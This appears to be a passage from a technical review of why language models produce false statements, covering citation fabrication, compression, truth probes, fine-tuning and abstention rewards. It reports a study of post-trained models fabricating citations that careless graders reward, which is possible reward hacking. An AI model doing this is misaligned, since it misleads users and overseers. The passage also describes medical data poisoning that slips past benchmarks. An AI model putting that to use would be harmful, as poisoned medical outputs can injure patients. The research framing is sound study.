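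In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the effect of a related incentive. People and reward models that compare answers may prefer one that cites sources, and they seldom check whether the sources exist. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

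To test whether incentives led models to fabricate citations, Naboulsi compared questions about real but little-cited works with questions that had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to have learned a suitable source for either kind. If it fabricates only because it lacks knowledge, the two kinds should give similar results. If training has rewarded fabrication, the results should differ, because an honest answer would be different for each kind. Naboulsi predicted beforehand that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. The results did not show this, either with the original twelve versions or after three more were added. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve versions, and an 83% chance with fifteen.

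A simple scoring model based only on surface features of citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. So a careless grader would reward the behaviour. But the models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite sources they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between these explanations.

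## Whether predicting text favours true statements over false ones

In the bridge example, the loss was lowest when the model gave each date a probability equal to the share of documents that stated it, regardless of which date was true. But that calculation treated the date as an isolated fact. Real documents also mention related facts, such as who was mayor when the bridge opened and which ferry stopped running afterwards, and some researchers argue that these connections make true statements easier to predict than false ones. The dispute is about falsehoods in the training text, since Kalai and colleagues' bound already covers errors that arise even from error-free text.

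### The argument from consistency

True statements agree with one another because they describe the same world. If a bridge opened in 1932, then the mayor who cut the ribbon held office in 1932, and the ferry it replaced stopped running at about that time. A model that has learned these links can predict many sentences from a few facts. A mistaken opening date of 1931 doesn't follow from the other facts, so the model has to store it separately. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued more broadly that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it.

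The minimum description length principle makes the argument more precise. It says that the best model M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Suppose a text contains 10,000 multiplication problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The correct answers all follow from one rule, which a model needs to store only once. If each wrong answer is one of 12 possible mistakes, chosen at random, then recording the mistake takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, per problem. That comes to about 36,000 bits in total. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the rule and neglect the mistakes.

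The argument against this is that a false rule also needs storing only once if all the wrong answers follow it. For example, the correct rule a(b + c) = ab + ac is at least as long as the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c. Errors that follow one rule are called coherent errors, and a since-abandoned medical doctrine that textbooks taught for decades could be coherent in the same way. A popular falsehood that every document repeats in the same form is as easy to predict as a popular truth.

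The argument that predicting text favours truth also depends on the model learning imperfectly. A model that fitted the 10,000 problems exactly would assign half the probability to the correct answers, whether the errors were random or coherent. Any preference for the correct answers must therefore come from what a model learns first or what it fails to learn.

### Mathematics problems solved rightly and wrongly

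*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov, is the most direct test of this argument. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. With random errors, a step in the wrong solution went wrong unpredictably, giving 2x + 11, for example. With coherent errors, every wrong solution to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

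Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the text scores exactly 50%, however many kinds of error there are. The table compares this measure with two narrower ones, which cover only the one wrong solution that the text contained. All figures are percentages.

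| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the text | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution ranked higher | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

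The model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when errors were random, 9 points more than frequency matching would give. When errors were coherent, models of all sizes showed no preference. The last column includes only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions were equally long, because shorter strings tend to have a higher probability. Without that restriction, the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, since the incorrect solutions were slightly shorter on average.

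Researchers who study contradictory training text usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the preference for correct answers look much larger. Suppose a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 mistakes goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each mistake about 4%. Because the correct solution is 12 times as likely as any single mistake, the model gets a perfect score on pairs, even though it would write a wrong solution half the time. For the largest model in the table, the single-error share was 27.6 points above 50% and the pair score was 37.4 points above, three and four times the excess on the full measure.

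Small models give a lot of probability to strings that never appeared in their training text, so the low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they favoured errors, and could hide a weak tendency to favour correct solutions. On a related set of problems with no errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest model gave it only 64.1%. On a second set of problems from a different generator, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

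Krestnikov also trained models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they had not seen. They gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability when the alternative contained random errors, and 49.3% to 50.7% when the errors were coherent. The preference did not grow with model size over this range. An older design with 413 million parameters gave the correct solution only 51.2% against random errors, so the effect may depend partly on the architecture.

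### When errors outnumber correct answers

Models usually gave coherent errors higher probability than correct solutions when the errors were more common. When 60% of solutions were false, the smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, it did so in 90%. The pairwise measure is fair here because each problem had only one possible false solution. These percentages are shares of problems, not probabilities, so a model could rank the false solution higher in 72% of pairs while giving it only slightly more probability in each.

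Random errors had much less effect. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching.

Errors that differ from one another do less damage than errors that agree, even if the model doesn't favour true statements. Suppose the seven wrong documents about the bridge had each given a different year. A model that matched the text would give 1932 a probability of 0.3 and each of the seven wrong years 0.1. Software that always picked the most probable answer would then pick 1932, but it would pick 1931 if all seven documents gave that year. Krestnikov saw a similar difference when models wrote their own solutions by always picking the most probable token. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved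 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained on coherent errors.

People make many different mistakes about a well-documented fact, so the correct answer is usually the most common single answer. This probably explains much of the impression that language models tend towards the truth. The correct answer may not be the most common one when many people share the same misconception.

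### Claims that did not survive better measurement

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov claimed that models prefer correct answers more strongly when the false alternative takes more bits to describe. In one experiment, wrong solutions followed either a single false rule or one of two chosen at random for each problem. Adding the second rule raised pair accuracy, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share of probability against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The rise in pair accuracy seemed to support the claim, but the second rule had only divided the same probability between two wrong solutions.

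Another experiment used a single false rule that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with the claims that models actively prefer coherent errors to correct solutions and that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors. Compression still motivates the experiments, but they do not demonstrate it as a mechanism.

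A further experiment, in which a rule determined which error went with each problem, suggests that predictability matters more than length. When the rule depended on one visible digit, the models could learn it, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the rule was too complicated to learn, the share stayed above 50%. Even with the learnable rule, the correct solution had about twice the probability of the error the rule selected. The fall could therefore reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a preference for the false one.

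Two results do not fit a simple contrast between random and coherent errors. In the first, the false rule with one constant was coherent, but the correct solution still had more than half of the probability at every size. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In the second, the problems contained checks that linked different areas of mathematics, and models favoured the correct solution over a coherent error in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with 47% to 51% without the checks. This fits the argument from consistency, since a false rule is at a greater disadvantage when it has to agree with other things the model has learned. Krestnikov measured this effect only with pairs and does not interpret the trend with size.

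One author ran these experiments, nearly all on generated mathematics, with models far smaller than commercial ones. The result for coherent errors carried over to ordinary prose. When Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", the models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. This method could not properly test the preference for true text over random errors, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to list. But few outside facts contradict invented rules of arithmetic or swapped names, while a false claim on the web may conflict with thousands of other documents. The experiments show that training does not in general remove coherent falsehoods, but they don't show how often such conflicts expose one in real text.

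### Directions inside a model that track truth

A model might represent whether a statement is true even if it doesn't always produce true statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the internal vector at the end of each sentence. When they plotted these vectors, true and false statements formed separate groups, so that one direction in the space led from the false group to the true group. The models had received no true-or-false labels for the statements.

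They also tested whether the models used this information. In one test, they asked a model whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. When they replaced the vectors at the end of the statement with those the model had computed for the same sentence about Toronto, the model shifted towards answering "TRUE".

The direction might only separate probable sentences from improbable ones. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gave France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, so true negated statements tended to be less probable than false ones. A direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds therefore can't only measure probability.

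A single direction can work for both plain and negated statements in some layers of a model but not in others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities and applied them to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes labelled almost all the true negated statements false and the false ones true, but in the middle layers they classified them correctly. Truth directions were reliable mainly for statements that need only recall. They failed when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

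In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why training on prediction would produce such a direction. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that distinguishes pages of true statements from pages of false ones can therefore predict the next claim better.

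They built a simple case in which each example states two facts. With probability ρ, both are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible wrong answers, recognising which kind of example it is reduces the loss on the second fact by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

Knowing whether an example is true provides 1 bit of information when half of the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small transformers learned to separate true examples from false ones. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500.

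Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real text, using a set of labelled news articles. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that two companies did not merge, the merger would be labelled false.

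When two false sentences came before a statement about which language someone speaks, Llama 3 8B gave the correct language less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true sentences. Shifting the model's internal vectors in the direction of truth tended to raise the probability again. So the model uses its information about truth, but that information can help it predict false statements as well as true ones, because a document that contains falsehoods is likely to contain more of them.

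The word "truth" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. In the simple case, the true answer is by definition the one that appears most often with its subject. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements for their main tests, and nearly all text is right about where Paris is. A direction that tracked what reliable-looking documents usually say would therefore pass the same tests as one that tracked truth. Telling them apart would require testing facts that most documents get wrong, such as the bridge's opening date.

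### Common misconceptions and the sources that repeat them

TruthfulQA, a set of questions published in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. Early models often did. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues found that Alpaca, an early chat model, answered only 39% of 164 test questions truthfully.

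They then trained Alpaca on correct answers to the other TruthfulQA questions, and its score on the test questions rose to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type has no effect on personality can't have taught the model anything about climate. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help.

"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" proposes that the web contains groups of sources that resemble one another in style and reliability, which it calls personas. The BBC and *The New York Times* write in similar ways and agree on many facts, while conspiracy sites share other habits. A model that learns to imitate both groups can infer from a question which kind of source would answer it. As evidence, the paper reports that a classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's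 answer would be truthful, using only the model's internal vectors for the question.

One study tested the role of the training text by training small models on arithmetic equations from invented sources. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, two sources were usually right about every operation and two were usually wrong. In the other, each source was right about different operations. The models could apply what they had learned about a source's reliability to new operations only in the first version. On this account, training on prediction can teach a model to separate truth from falsehood only if reliable sources have something recognisable in common.

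Truthfulness probably carries over less than the jump from 39% to 74% suggests. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to answer "no" out of habit. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%.

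More recent chat models do much better on well-known misconceptions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. All three rejected every myth, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. This doesn't show that predicting text favours truth, because developers had trained these models further after pretraining. Famous myths also have many published rebuttals, which a model can learn to predict.

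*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared older models' answers with the documents they had trained on. When researchers asked directly about the evidence for unsupported medical claims, 85% of the models' responses denied the claims and 10% supported them. The wording of the question affected the answers. All the models answered that there was no evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan T5 gave technical-sounding explanations. Models also repeated a claim more often when a larger share of the training documents that discussed it supported it. This share predicted their answers better than the number of supporting documents did, so published rebuttals seem to make models less likely to repeat a claim. The finding is a correlation, but it is what one would expect from the loss function.

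### Formal text and agreement with the majority

Models can also favour some documents over others when they learn conflicting facts. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles and repeated equally often. For example, Olivia Hamilton's birthplace might be Nanjing in the newspaper-style text and Paris in the novel-style text.

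| Comparison | Facts from the first kind of text preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |

Each fact had only two competing versions, so the problem that inflates Krestnikov's pairwise scores does not arise. The preference for newspapers persisted when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, and it grew with model size within one family.

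Li and colleagues suspected that models had learned to favour formal text because it usually agrees with other text. To test this, they trained a model on biographies attributed to two invented groups of newspapers. For some people, up to nine out of ten further biographies agreed with the first group. For others, the training text contained only one biography from each group, with conflicting facts. The model came to favour the first group's facts about these people too, although nothing else in the text supported them. The same method could remove the preference for newspaper style, or reverse it in favour of novels when most other biographies agreed with the novels.

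This lets a model depart from a simple majority. If engineers' reports gave 1932 and tourist leaflets gave 1931, the model could assign 1932 a probability above its 30% share because engineers' reports tend to agree with other documents. This would often help, since careful writers are more likely to be right. But the model has learned which sources agree with the majority, so it would favour a falsehood written in formal prose in the same way. The experiments used invented people and a model that had finished pretraining, so they don't show how strong this effect is when a model first learns from the web.

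### A small share of false medical text

Medicine has many formal, consistent falsehoods. In 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study.

The researchers used a dataset called The Pile and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information in one of these fields with false text. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the amount of false text to 0.001% of all the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still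 contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unaltered model, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm at this level as significant.

The share of false text among text on the same topic matters more than its overall share of 0.001%. The 60 topics accounted for about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, or 0.075% each on average. If all the false text concerned one average topic, it would make up roughly 1% of the text about that topic. That is far from a majority, and Krestnikov's results suggest that a model would seldom rate such a rare falsehood as more probable than the truth. But a model that samples its answers will sometimes produce a claim to which it assigns a low probability, and one wrong dose can injure a patient. Frequency alone does not explain the harm on topics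 that the researchers had left untouched. The persona hypothesis might explain it if the false text made the model more likely to write like an unreliable source in general, but the study did not test this.

Standard benchmarks did not detect the problem, as the altered models scored about as well on five medical benchmarks as models trained on the original data. This may be because a benchmark of exam questions covers few of the affected topics and records only whether the model ranked the right option first, which a small shift in probability will rarely change. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the primary signal of safety. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair the models, but checking their statements against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful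 content.

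## What a different training objective changes

Training a model to predict text doesn't generally favor a true date over a false one that most documents repeat, so developers also train models in other ways. With the bridge, they could train the model on examples that give the true year, 1932, which would change what the weights store. They could reward right answers to other questions, hoping to improve how well the model retrieves what it has already stored. Or they could reward it for answering "I don't know" when its confidence is low, which would change only its output. Any of these could lower the error rate, so a lower rate alone doesn't show which change occurred.

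### Training on example answers

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

They first had to find out which facts the model could already recall. They prompted it with each question alongside ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

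| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

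They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on facts that were in none of the sets. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that a model had become worse at using what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half of the examples were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% within the first ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. Across all the sets, the relationship was close to a straight line:

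test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%, a loss of about 4 points, which matches the observed drop.

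The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. A model trained only on unknown examples answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly after a short run, but 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. They also found that accuracy fell, though by less, on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning set. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to more errors about who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

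### Why new facts disturb old ones

Later work points to a more specific cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and saw the same pattern. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

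The researchers considered three explanations: a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, a shortage of capacity, and interference between similar names. To tell these apart, they taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new places, its score on real places fell by 39 points when the new names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random identifiers.

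With 10,000 new places, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 for names with two pieces replaced by random characters, 7.2 for names with one piece replaced, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The loss was larger for the kinds of names whose vectors, before any fine-tuning, were more similar to the model's vectors for real cities.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because assigning a million places to about 200 countries takes roughly 8 million bits, and a model of this size could hold about 3 billion at 2 bits per parameter. The habit explanation is harder to dismiss, because a habit that a model learns from strings like Loc_fcfb46ee might not carry over to questions about Milan, and interference between similar names does not obviously explain why new facts about locations would harm answers about founders.

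Interference does follow from the key-value picture of memory, because similar names have overlapping keys. When the model learns a new fact, the score of each possible answer for an old subject changes by

step size × (match between that answer and the new one) × (overlap between the two keys)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan as well. The model starts to place Milan in Greece once such increases add up to more than the original lead of "Italy". Facts about new places in different countries change the scores in different directions and partly cancel out, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts. A hundred times as many new facts would disturb an old one about ten times as much. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025) reports a result consistent with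 this account, that newly learned answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts.

On this view, the link between Milan and Italy is still in the weights, but a competing answer scores higher. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors may be failures of recall rather than lost facts. Testing the old facts in their original contexts, as Calderon and colleagues did, would help settle this.

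Two changes to training prevented most of the damage. One was to update only the attention layers. The model then learned the question format and kept its old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. The other, self-distillation, adds a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(snapshot ‖ model)

The snapshot is a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning, and the KL term keeps the model's output probabilities close to the copy's. With this term, the model learned almost as many new facts as without it, but its accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of 15. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well.

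The problem is milder with ordinary training data. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, the model's score was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. After self-distillation, the score was 3.1 points higher than at the start.

### Rewarding correct answers

Unlike an example answer, which shows a model what to write, a reward for correctness only indicates whether the model's answer was right, so it carries very little information about any particular fact. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Reasoning* whether such a reward could still improve recall.

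The researchers trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on factual questions. The models had to answer without thinking first, and a larger model judged each answer right or wrong. The researchers removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so a model could not improve by memorising the answers it was rewarded for. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training.

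| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain over all twelve results was about 27%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less on Natural Questions and slightly lowered Llama's score. A majority vote over 32 answers from the original models also helped only a little. The gains carried over when the researchers trained on one question set and tested on another, except where SimpleQA was involved. On Natural Questions, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gained as much as the small models, rising from 34.6% to 49.6%.

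To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model. They then looked at the Natural Questions test questions for which that model's most probable answer was wrong. If 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time. If none had been right, it answered correctly 6 to 13% of the time. One or two samples from a trained model included a right answer about as often as 16 or 32 from the original. With 256 samples from each, the difference nearly disappeared.

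Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward moved probability towards answers the model could already produce, and did not add facts. The result with 256 samples is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that had stored only the decade in which a bridge opened would almost certainly produce the right year at least once in 256 samples. But training on other questions couldn't teach that model which of the ten years was right, so the rise in first-choice accuracy on facts that the training never covered is better evidence. The information behind those answers must already have been in the weights, although the model may have inferred some of the answers from it rather than storing them directly.

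The most useful training questions were the ones that the original model seemed unable to answer. Those with no right answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. An equally large set of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. The algorithm helps to explain this. It has the model write a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the rest:

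advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has 16 answers, each rewarded 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, which is 15 times the 0.26 that each right answer gets when 15 are right. Rare successes are therefore reinforced much more strongly than routine ones. If no answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is probably why SimpleQA scores did not improve.

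In the earlier experiment on new facts, a fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. These results show that some facts can be recovered even when they never appear in 128 answers, so some of the knowledge that looked new may already have been weakly stored.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Rewarding only correct answers makes guessing worthwhile, for the same reason that right-or-wrong test scoring does. The simplest remedy is to include "I don't know" among the example answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their half-and-half set, using "I don't know" as the answer to every unknown question. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model declined some questions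 it could have answered.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead used a reward that scored a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. They compared this with a two-way reward that gave −1 for anything but a right answer, including "I don't know". The next table gives the expected reward for a model with an 80% or a 30% chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Answering, either reward | Declining, two-way reward | Declining, three-way reward |
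|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |

With the two-way reward, answering is always better than declining. The three-way reward is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5, so declining is better when the chance of being right is below 0.5.

The group of sampled answers provides an estimate of that chance, so training doesn't need a separate one. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". Under the three-way reward, each abstention has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong answer −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to decline that question. If the other six answers had been right, each abstention would have had an advantage of −1.7. Under the two-way reward, all eight answers in the original example score −1, so training favors neither abstaining nor answering wrongly.

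The next table gives closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Example answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Example answers, with "I don't know" where the model was always wrong | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
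| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by about one percentage point. This is mostly a change in what the model says. The two-way reward improved recall, raising the share of right answers by 4.6 points, but it also eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers by 10 points. In a Qwen model, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers fell by more than in the first model, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

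The trained models still answered hard questions too often. A well-calibrated model under this reward would answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly.

### A medical model trained with a fact checker

Medical answers are often several paragraphs long, so a single mark of right, wrong or declined doesn't suit them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes training a medical model with 235 billion parameters by rewarding accuracy claim by claim. A small model split each response into factual claims. A second program searched clinical guidelines and other medical sources, then labelled each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

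Simply penalising the share of bad claims had failed in two ways. The model could dilute its errors with true but trivial statements, or it could write very little. The developers therefore merged claims that had the same meaning and gave more weight to claims that were central to the response. They also scaled the penalty by how good the response was in other respects:

reward = task reward − λ · (weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims)

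The task reward is a score from 0 to 1 based on a list of medical criteria. The factor λ is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75, one half at 0.85 and close to 1 above 0.95. Making a poor response more useful therefore raises the total reward more than making it more accurate, and the reverse is true for a good response.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
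| Baichuan-M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the factual penalty | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by doctors. The penalty nearly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. The test for refuted claims used a stricter version of the checking system that had supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that system accepts.

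The developers also used knowledge probes to compare the model's claims with what its parameters appeared to hold. Among supported claims, 88.3% agreed with the model's internal knowledge. Among refuted claims, the share that agreed rose to 44.9% with the factual penalty. The developers call these matching but refuted claims "honest errors", because the model repeats something false that it has stored. They conclude that the penalty kept the model closer to what it had already stored and did not add knowledge.

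The rise supports that conclusion, because a penalty that removes false claims contradicting the model's own knowledge would make honest errors a larger share of those that remain. But *Baichuan-M3* overstates this result by calling the remaining errors predominantly honest. Only 44.9% of the refuted claims were honest errors, and the rest still disagreed, at least partly, with what the probes found inside the model. Better recall could in principle remove the errors that disagreed with the probes, while the honest ones would need a correction to the weights or an outside source.

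### Keeping facts out of the loss

All these methods start from a model that has already memorised many facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining loss so that the model would store fewer facts.

They had a language model go through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and insert a database lookup before each simple fact. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" gained a query for Napoleon's birth date, followed by the date that the database returned, before the original text continued. They then trained new models on this text with a modified loss:

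loss = −Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The factor mₜ is 0 for the tokens that the database returned and 1 for all others, so training never penalises the model for failing to predict the returned date. The date in the original sentence still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup a few tokens earlier. The model has to learn when to send a query and what to put in it. When the trained model writes a query, software fetches the value from a database of 54.6 million facts.

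| Model with 382 million parameters | Biography claims supported (FActScore) | Facts completed correctly (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited memory, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Limited memory, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With the database on, the small model came close to the 34.0% that Llama 2 7B scored on the biographies with about 18 times as many parameters. On general language tests, it did as well as the ordinary model of its size. But its scores with the database on are open-book, and only the last row measures parametric knowledge.

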